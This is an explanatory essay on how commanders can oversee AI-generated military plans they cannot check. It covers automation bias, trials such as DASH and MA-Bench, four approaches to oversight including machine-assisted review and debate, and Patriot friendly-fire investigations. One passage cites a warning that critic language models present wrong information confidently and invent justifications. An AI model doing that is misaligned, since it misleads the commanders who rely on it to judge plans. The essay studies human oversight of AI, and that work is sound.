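# Overseeing machine-generated military plans that commanders cannot independently evaluate

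## What it means to approve a plan one cannot check

Military commanders rarely write their own plans. A staff studies the situation, drafts several plans, compares them and brings them to the commander, who picks one, changes it or tells the staff to start again. Armed forces have begun to hand part of this drafting to AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which continuously scans intelligence and operational data and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). Humans still select the targets. People therefore still approve what the machine proposes, but it is hard to say what their approval is worth when they cannot tell whether the proposal is good.

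A course of action (COA) is a candidate plan for a military task that states who does what, where, when and with which forces. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide planning into mission analysis, which works out the task and its limits; COA development; COA analysis, in which the staff tests each option in wargames and simulations; and the decision. A decision support system is software that helps with any of this but leaves the formal decision to a person. A machine planner is an AI system that generates or ranks COAs. A commander who uses one has moved from planning by hand with his staff towards what engineers call supervisory control, in which he monitors an automated process and steps in when he sees a need.

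### What there is to check in a plan

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory had a language model plan an attack across a river with four bridges, against an enemy who held the main crossings. Any plan for such an attack contains facts, assumptions, predictions, and value judgments, and a commander can check some of these much more easily than others.

The facts in a plan, such as where the bridges are and how many tanks are ready, are the easiest part for a commander to check, provided he has evidence independent of both the machine and the data it used, such as a scout's report on a bridge. If he compares the plan with a map display that draws on the machine's own database, he learns only whether the machine copied the database correctly.

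Planners make assumptions so that they can keep planning when facts are missing. They may assume, for example, that the bridges will bear the weight of tanks or that the enemy will stay put overnight. A commander usually cannot verify these assumptions before he must decide, but he can ask whether they are plausible, what happens to the plan if they are false, and who is watching for signs of that. He can ask these questions only about assumptions the planner has stated.

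Some predictions in a plan are easier to check than others. A junior officer can recalculate how far a column can drive on its fuel. Whether the enemy will pull back its artillery once the second bridge falls is a judgement about what another person will decide, and the only full test is to carry out the plan. Even then, the commander learns only how that plan went, not how the others would have gone.

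Choices of value concern how much one thing is worth relative to another. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of US joint planning doctrine, defines planning as deciding how to use military means to reach objectives "within an acceptable level of risk". Evidence cannot settle what level is acceptable. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, Army doctrine makes the commander responsible for framing the problem, defining the end state and accepting risk, while the staff does the supporting work. These choices are the commander's to make, and he does not need to be better than the machine to make them, but they depend on predictions. A commander who accepts a one-in-twenty chance of losing a battalion has made a real decision only if that estimate is roughly right, and if the estimate came from the machine, a good part of the decision did too.

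How much of a plan a commander can check depends on the task, the time available and the planner. Sometimes he could check the whole plan, but not before he has to decide, and more staff officers or a later deadline would solve the problem. Sometimes he can check parts of the plan, such as fuel, routes and legal limits, but has no way to check others however long he has. And there may be plans he cannot check at all, because the planner is so much more capable than he is that he can neither follow its reasoning nor see why its option is better than the obvious one. People who study the moves of superhuman game-playing programs have the same difficulty.

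Commanders have never been able to check the forecasts in a plan, whoever wrote it, so they normally approve plans they can check only in part. But a commander knows something about how human staff officers go wrong. He has had their training and often their jobs, he knows which of them is an optimist, and he can keep asking why until he hears a bad reason. He is much less able to judge a machine planner in these ways, and its plans arrive faster.

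### Bainbridge's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A company installs an automatic control system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. If the decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than he can, weighing more dimensions and applying more exact criteria, so he cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. At best he can judge at a more general level whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the work, it is unclear whether he should believe the computer or himself when they disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor has "an impossible task".

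Her solution was that if a person must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even where that is technically not the most efficient way. The buyer then loses some of the advantage he bought the machine for. She also saw that the problem gets worse over time. People learn a process by using it and seeing the results, so the first people to monitor an automated plant rely on skills from their years of manual work, and their successors will not have those skills. The same worry applies to a staff college graduate who has only edited machine plans.

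Her argument needs adjusting for war planning. Checking a campaign plan is harder in one respect, because there is no known trajectory to compare it against, as there is for the variables in a batch of chemicals. It is easier in another, because she argued that checking is impossible in real time, and a headquarters writing a campaign plan may have weeks.

A commander in the monitor's position can rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject correct machine advice in favour of his own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias takes the form of commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the machine failed to flag), and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that imperfect decision aids lead to both. Warning people against automation bias or algorithm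 aversion is of limited use if they cannot tell good advice from bad, because they can only trust all of the advice more or all of it less, which reduces one error but increases the other.

### Why a proof is easier to accept than a plan

Bainbridge's trap arises only where judging a decision takes about as much ability as making it, and in mathematics judging can take much less. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist, the company formulated its results fully in Lean, a language for writing proofs so explicitly that a small program can check that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Someone who cannot follow the argument can still accept the theorem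 if he trusts the checking program and he or a specialist confirms that the formal statement means what the ordinary one means. Confirming this is a far smaller job than following the proof. Anthropic, another AI company, used both human review and Lean to check an earlier result in number theory found by its model Claude. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and a member of staff produced a Lean version that passed a standard validation tool.

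No one can prove from axioms that a military plan will succeed with tolerable losses, partly because the outcome depends on what the enemy does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) says that military planning "rarely admits a single correct answer". Some parts of a plan can still be checked mechanically. Goecks and Waytowich wrote the customary tests for a course of action (COA) into their model's instructions. A COA should be feasible within the available time, space and resources, suitable for accomplishing the mission, acceptable in its balance of losses and risk against the advantage gained, and distinguishable from the other options. Software can check much of a COA's feasibility, which depends largely on fuel, range and timing, and can help show whether two options really differ. But judging suitability requires predicting how a thinking opponent will act, and judging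 acceptability requires deciding how much loss and risk the advantage is worth. Certifying the parts that software can check would be useful, as long as nobody took it to mean that the whole plan was sound.

### How good machine planners are

The gap between checking and planning matters because machine planners have not performed poorly in tactical tests. If they had, a commander could safely ignore them.

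COA-GPT, the river-crossing experiment, is an early case. Goecks and Waytowich gave GPT-4 models the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and ran the resulting plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A plan gained ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly loss. After feedback from a person, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. Its plans lost more friendly units than the expert did, possibly because the model issued one order per unit at the start, while the expert steered his forces with mouse and keyboard throughout. Anyone could check a plan by running it ten times against the game's built-in enemy, which held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, but commanders cannot test a plan this way against a real opponent.

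The US Air Force has run a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build planning tools and military operators work with and against them. Major General Robert Claude said that in DASH-2, in 2025, people using traditional methods produced three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is about 400 times the rate. He added that not all the machine COAs were completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking the right kind of sensor for the weather.

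The Air Force's own account sounds more favorable. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reported that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. The two statements are compatible if the people also made many mistakes. Henley also reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, and that one algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time before a possible adjustment. At that rate, about 90 in a batch of 300 would be faulty. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes, and ten seconds is not long to notice a wrong sensor. The task was also narrow, since it involved matching weapons to targets that somebody had already identified.

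DASH-3, held that September, required fuller plans and produced the result that people quote. Of the best tool's COAs, 97 percent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of those made by people. People typically took around 19 minutes, and the machines took less than one. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. The participants, mostly Air Force people with experience of air operations, worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company whose tool scored 97 percent had reworked the briefing material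 for its software beforehand, cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the narrative documents. Generating COAs is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said that none of the industry tools was ready for operational use.

The first two caveats lower the human score and the third raises the machine's, so the true gap between a good tool and a practised crew on familiar work is probably smaller than 49 points. The comparison also has a selection problem, because it sets the best of several tools against people in general. Henley explained in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather and that staff entered events such as airfield closures by hand. General Claude's example of a DASH-2 error involved weather, so DASH-3 only lightly tested a known source of error in the earlier tools.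 One operator, a lieutenant, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", good foundations that still needed work.

Still, the margin is wide enough to remain after a fair amount of discounting, and it makes Bainbridge's question concrete. Suppose 970 of 1,000 machine plans are workable, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones but wrongly rejects one good plan in ten. (Both review rates are invented, because DASH-3 did not measure reviewing.) He stops 15 bad plans and 97 good ones. If people write the 112 replacements and 48 percent of those work, the headquarters ends up with about 927 workable plans, fewer than the 970 it would have had without review. If the machine writes the replacements and succeeds at its usual rate, the total is about 982. A veto can therefore do more harm than good, depending on what replaces the rejected plan. This calculation counts all failures equally,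 but some are worse than others, and a reviewer who caught the few catastrophic plans could be worth having even if he also rejected many good ones.

The Air Force could publish a viability score only because its evaluators could tell a workable plan from an unworkable one. The DASH plans are therefore among those that people can check given time. They addressed tactical problems that had a stated task and known forces and were over in an hour.

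Later rounds have widened the task, but no comparable scores have been published. A trial in May 2026 chained three functions together: identifying what could be done about a target, matching weapons to it and generating the COA. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain said that his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Another DASH, in July 2026, moved towards game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no viability figures, perhaps because it is hard to say what would count as valid when there is no perfect answer.

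### Above the tactical level

A campaign differs from a tactical problem in more than size. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, writes that the tactical level accomplishes a specific task, while the operational level above it has to coordinate several lines of effort towards a strategic aim. Reinforcing one line of effort may win a local success but exhaust the force elsewhere. A campaign plan consists more of predictions and value judgements, and less of arithmetic, than a tactical plan does.

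No published test in 2026 has compared machine campaign plans with human ones and scored the outcome. The closest is *MA-Bench*, by Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Scale AI, a company that also sells planning tools to the US military. It tests mission analysis, the step in which a staff states the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve partly contradictory documents, and listed 1,257 specific points that a sound brief should make or mistakes that it should avoid. Another AI model then graded briefs from twenty models against that list. The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, the pass rate was 58% on points that a single document states outright and 33% on judgements that the reader has to infer. For example, one packet describes an operation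 to protect Cuban civilians alongside contingency plans for regime change, and whoever writes the brief has to infer that the two must be kept visibly separate.

Six in ten failures on required points were omissions, which are hard for a commander to catch because they leave no wrong sentence in the brief. The briefs also contained factual errors, including unconfirmed reports presented as established, but a commander with independent evidence could find those.

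The score does not show that the models are worse than a human staff. A brief takes a planning team a week or more to write, so nobody wrote human ones for comparison. The human graders also disagreed: four qualified planners judged the same 190 items using written pass conditions and split two against two on 26. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A commander without such conditions can hardly expect every competent colleague to judge a brief the same way he does.

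*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports near-expert reasoning on strategic problems and a rise in doctrinal consistency from 68 to 91 percent. But a plan can follow doctrine fully and still fail, so consistency is weak evidence of quality.

Experience at a working headquarters suggests that problems with a plan's value choices are hard to spot. Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* how his team used language models in real campaign planning, partly through the military's Maven Smart System. When asked to define the command's roles and missions, the models kept producing tidy frameworks that were easy to defend. Each failed at a different point, usually because it implicitly ranked one of the command's roles above another. Denzel argues that campaign priorities are choices nobody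 can prove correct in advance, and that a well-ordered machine plan makes it easy to miss that no one has made them. He has seen staffs treat a coherent recommendation as a decision. His own team used the frameworks' failures to identify where the commander's judgement was needed, and eventually advised him to stop looking for a single framework and accept that the command had three separate roles.

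## Four views on how commanders should oversee machine plans

Denzel's team could see where each machine framework failed because its members knew their own command well and had time to look. People who write about military AI disagree about what to do when a commander has less knowledge and less time. Some want a trained commander to accept or reject every plan on its merits (approving each plan). Others would stop machines from proposing plans that people cannot check, or from proposing them too fast to check (limiting machine planning). Others want the armed forces to test the planner and limit its authority before anyone uses it (approving the planner in advance). Researchers who work on supervising strong AI systems suggest giving the commander other AI systems to help judge the plan (machine-assisted review). Few people hold only one of these views, and several writers below support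 parts of two.

### Approving each plan

A commander has information that the machine never receives. He has heard his superior explain the operation's purpose. He may know that an ally will close its airfields if the first strike hits a port, or that the battalion due to cross the river first has not slept for two days. He can therefore improve the machine's plan even if the machine is the better planner, as long as the plan's mistakes come from missing information that he has.

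This is the best answer supporters of the view have to Bainbridge. A commander who rejects a plan because of what his ally told him that morning is using information the planner lacks, whereas her monitor had to compete with the machine at its own job. But the argument implies that the commander's veto becomes less valuable as his staff enter more of what he knows into the planner.

Supporters also doubt that a machine's inputs could ever be complete. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major writing about tools such as COA-GPT, draws on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to argue that numbers leave out courage and the will to fight, that the enemy reacts, and that reports from the field are often wrong. His main historical example is Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary who brought quantitative management to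 the Vietnam War. The Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units inflated the count to please their superiors. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 percent of American commanders had thought the count was an effective measure. The commanders' judgement was better than the metric, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using the metric for years.

The view also rests on legal responsibility. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that binds most states but not the United States, places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and must weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate. A court can usefully question a commander, but not software, about the reasons for that judgment. Supporters add that a person who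 expects to answer for a plan will read it more carefully.

They also think training can teach a commander to rely on the machine more where it is usually right and less where it is usually wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends thorough training in what a decision support system can and cannot do, and formal qualifying exams for people involved in lethal operations. An officer could learn to trust the machine's fuel calculations more than its forecasts of the enemy because, as CSET notes, no models accurately predict people. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot air defence system, thought the Army had badly underestimated how much training such supervision takes.

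### Which rules reach planning software

Official texts on military AI repeatedly mention human judgement, and people who think commanders should approve each plan often cite these passages, but most of the texts cover only weapons.

The best-known view is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the department can field weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets with no further human action. The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover a program that drafts courses of action for a commander. The department's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, apply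 to its AI capabilities in general, including machine planners. They require personnel to use appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for how they use AI, but they do not require anyone to review each plan.

The 2023 text may change. It was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when the law and policy site Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell in early September.

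Some analysts want the new version of the directive to cover more software. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions. They would extend it to any software that selects targets and directs force without further intervention by a human operator. Their definition would still leave planning software outside the rules for autonomous systems if a commander must sign its proposals, however little thought the commander gives them.

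The June memorandum covers AI across the national security agencies, including planning tools. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where "controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it. It does not require a person to approve each output. Its clause on commanders' accountability concerns privacy and civil liberties, not the quality of plans.

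The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the text closest to the view that commanders should approve each plan. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It covers decision support systems as well as weapons. The endorsing states agreed that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

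The newest international text is a report by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He described requirements for control and human judgement, to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict, and for people to be able to understand the weapons' use and expected effects. The report covers only weapons, and it sets out elements for a possible agreement but is not itself a treaty.

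Governments also disagree about what they agreed to. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates later changed this to "control and human judgment", which no longer makes it obvious that the control is human. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

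A commander's duty to judge a machine plan therefore comes mostly from the ordinary law of war and ordinary command responsibilities. The rules written for AI add a duty of training and general care.

### Limiting machine planning

Supporters of limits expect approval to become a formality. On 16 September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled military decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing concerned targeting, but the incentives in a planning staff are similar. An officer who rejects a plan has to explain the delay and find a replacement, but approving it takes no further work. After fifty sound machine plans, an hour spent reviewing the next one looks wasted, so even diligent officers can end up signing plans with little or no review.

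The reviewers may also get worse at reviewing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, start from what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see the decisive point. Officers develop it by making judgements under uncertainty, and a staff that receives finished plans makes fewer of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add that if many headquarters use similar AI systems, they lose the variety of thinking that helps people notice deception or surprise. They also warn that developers can build in political choices that commanders never see, such as a default for how much risk to civilians offsets one friendly casualty. They want military academies to make officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging recommendations and keep a way of working without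 the software, but they do not call for a ban.

In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can end up taking the moral and legal blame when a complex automated system fails. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on operators who had only limited control over what the automation did.

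A commander who signs a plan because of a forecast he cannot test is in a similar position. Holding him responsible does not give him control over the forecast, and it may spare from blame the officials who bought the planner, the company that built it and the superior who set a ten-minute deadline. Supporters of having commanders approve each plan can reply that he chose to use the planner and could have refused. That reply works only if his staff could still write a plan without the planner and had enough time to do so.

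Denzel's argument about priorities is different because it would apply even to a planner that made no factual errors. Suppose a campaign has to protect shipping, reassure an ally, deter a second enemy and preserve the fleet. A language model can easily produce a plan with four balanced lines of effort, but if the force loses two ships, the plan gives no guidance about which objective to sacrifice. Denzel argues that better data or prompting cannot fix this, because someone with authority has to decide how much each objective matters, and analysis cannot find the answer in the data. Planning by hand was slow enough to make staffs dwell on such conflicts, whereas a coherent draft that arrives in seconds lets them move on to the briefing. A balanced plan also spares everyone from taking responsibility for letting one objective suffer.

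He wants other staffs to use machine framings as his team did, to identify the choices the commander has to make. That would mean more machine output, but also more time for people to work on it. He still belongs with the supporters of limits because he objects to treating a finished machine plan as ready for approval.

The limits would resemble what Bainbridge asked for in process plants. A headquarters might accept three courses of action instead of 300, require each to state its assumptions and its order of priorities, and refuse to begin the time allowed for a decision until the staff has had time to read them. This would obviously slow decisions, and an enemy may not accept the same limits. The plans may also be worse, given how badly people did against the best tool in DASH-3. Supporters can answer that DASH-3 gave everyone a stated task, so nobody had to choose between objectives.

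### Approving the planner in advance

On this view, people should exercise their judgement before deployment, when they have the best information. A commander reading one plan may be unable to tell whether it is good, but a test team that has seen several hundred plans from the same planner can find out where it tends to fail. For example, an operator with ten options to choose from could easily miss a sensor unsuited to the weather, the kind of error that turned up in DASH-2. A tester who compared results across many scenarios would see that the failures were concentrated in bad weather, and the service could then ban the planner's use in those conditions until the vendor fixed it. Testers also have weeks to work, with help from specialists and simulations.

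Directive 3000.09 already works this way for weapons. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. If the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval, the officials must review the system again. Warship commanders do something similar when they write doctrine statements, preset rules that govern which threats the Aegis combat system may engage automatically.

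CSET extends much of the approach to decision support. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, that units be certified regularly, and that a designated officer record errors and mishaps. An air headquarters could, for example, let a machine planner assign packages of up to ten aircraft, in clear weather, to targets that people have already identified, and send everything else to the staff. The commander would still choose the mission and the limits, and could withdraw the authority at any time.

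Commanders already oversee people this way. The army selects its captains through schools, exercises and earlier postings, and a general gives them a task with boundaries and lets them plan, without reviewing every company's plan. Supporters of advance approval want machine planners to earn limited authority in much the same way.

They can also argue that overruling a well-tested planner needs its own justification, since a veto can leave a headquarters with fewer workable plans, as in the worked example based on DASH-3. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a related argument by the philosopher Fritz, who in 2024 defended deferring to AI decision support under certain conditions. If the record shows that a commander makes results worse on average by overruling the planner, conscientious command may require him to do so less often.

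This view depends on test conditions resembling those of the war. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce. Approval for one job may also be weak evidence that a system can do another. For example, a program that recognises tanks reliably may be unable to plan a crossing. Wood and colleagues, who count generating and ranking courses of action among the uses of decision support, argue that criticisms of one use of military AI may not carry over to another, and the same applies to endorsements.

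Frequent model updates make this harder. In the June memorandum, the White House told agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. It also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and called for plans for an AI test range. A new model is in effect a new planner, so a service that replaces its model every few months may have good test results only for the previous one.

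### Machine-assisted review

In a 2022 essay, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that judging work is easier than producing it across a wide range of tasks. Someone who could never design a smartphone, for example, can usually tell which of two is better. A commander cannot try out two campaigns as he might try two phones, but supporters of machine-assisted review think AI can make the judging easier. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system.

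A plan for the river crossing might send tanks over the third bridge. On his own, the commander would have to think of everything that could be wrong with the plan. A second AI system, working as a critic, could report that the plan assumes the bridge can carry 60 tonnes, but that an engineer's survey from last spring put the limit at 40. The commander could then check this by sending for the survey or an engineer, so he would need only to recognise the flaw rather than find it himself.

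Such help would be most useful for finding omissions like those in the MA-Bench briefs, which a reader would struggle to notice alone. A critic might also propose a rival plan, or point out that the draft never ranks its four objectives. Debate is another version of the idea, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

Armed forces already use people in this role. Staffs have an officer play the enemy when they test a plan, and some headquarters have red teams that attack the staff's assumptions. These groups are small and slow, so they examine only the most important plans, whereas AI critics could examine every plan. Bondar and Mande mention companies whose tools trace how a model reached a decision and let the user define a good result before deployment.

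Supporters of machine-assisted review also argue that, under the other three approaches, a more capable planner is harder for people to oversee. With machine-assisted review, the advances that produce a stronger planner should also produce a stronger critic, so commanders could get better help as plans become harder to evaluate.

The critic helps only if the commander can tell sound objections from merely persuasive ones. CSET warns that large language models can present wrong information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. A critic with those faults could lead a commander to reject a good plan. If it comes from the same company as the planner, or uses the same database, it may also miss the planner's errors, which is the danger of uniformity that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe. If a shared database lists the wrong weight limit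 for the bridge, both systems will rely on the wrong figure. The commander still needs independent evidence for the most important claims.

### Where the views part

The disagreement turns largely on five questions of fact.

- **Do people notice when the machine is wrong?** Approving each plan requires that they do, often enough to make up for the good plans they reject. If they mostly do not, the case for limits or for advance approval becomes much stronger.
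- **Is there time to check?** A commander who could judge a plan in a day may have two minutes. Supporters of limits would slow the machine down, while supporters of advance approval would do the checking before the war. Machine critics might shorten the work, but the commander still has to read what they write.
- **Can training or design make people better at checking?** If better training or a better display greatly improves review, an armed force can keep individual approval and invest in its reviewers. If the gains are small or fade quickly, Elish's worry about blame becomes more serious.
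- **Do test results carry over to war?** Advance approval stands or falls on this. The answer may be yes for matching weapons to targets and no for a campaign against an enemy who has studied the planner.
- **Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger adviser?** Machine-assisted review needs the better argument to win most of the time before a judge who could not have produced it. It also needs this to hold for plans, where even experts disagree about what a good one looks like.

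The answers could differ between parts of the same plan. A commander might reasonably rely on prior testing for the fuel calculation, ask a machine critic to challenge the assumption about the bridge, and refuse to let any machine choose between the ally and the shipping lanes. Denzel's argument about priorities depends least on the five answers, because even if every forecast in the plan were correct, someone would still have to decide what the campaign is for.

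## What investigations of two shootdown cases, a collision and a false alarm found

Accident investigators have collected some of the best evidence on whether people notice a machine's mistakes in real operations, and whether they are right when they overrule it. Investigators can recover recordings, interview the crew and work out, sometimes to the second, what the equipment displayed and how everyone responded. The people in the cases below had to decide whether an object in the sky was a threat, or whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. None of them was judging a plan.

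### Patriot and the British Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were flying back to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an object coming straight at them, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.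 They queried the object electronically. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment that answers such queries automatically, but they received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

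The crew sought confirmation with an IFF query before they fired. But the software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one criterion for classifying an object as a hostile missile, so the query mostly returned information the software had already used. A broken transponder misled both the software and the crew in the same way.

The battery had little access to outside evidence that could have helped. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had no wider picture of the air traffic, and the inquiry thought that with a better picture they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because of the same poor communications.

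The crew had about one minute to decide according to the RAF, but less than ten seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a minute left little time to get information by radio relay. Waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the software was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The American investigation found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

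### Patriot and the Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they had batteries keep their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot missile destroyed Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him. White, a Navy pilot, had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003). According to US Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and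 concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch.

In Hawley's account, the launch was partly an accident. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

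According to this account, commanders had built a human veto into the process, but it failed because one man under pressure did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in. Approval should require an act that nobody could mistake for routine preparation. The same precaution would make sense in a headquarters where software starts sending orders once an officer marks a plan as ready.

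The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had earlier exposed Patriot's poor results in the 1991 Gulf War, suspected interference from nearby batteries, according to MIT Technology Review. Suppose, for illustration, that each radar shows a false missile on one occasion in a hundred. If the two radars err independently, both will show one on only one occasion in 10,000. If the same interference affects both, they may agree on one occasion in a hundred, and the second report adds no evidence to the first.

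An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The recommendation still fits Elish's argument about blame, because it concerned the person nearest the launch, who had chosen neither the software nor the training.

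### Why the crews trusted Patriot

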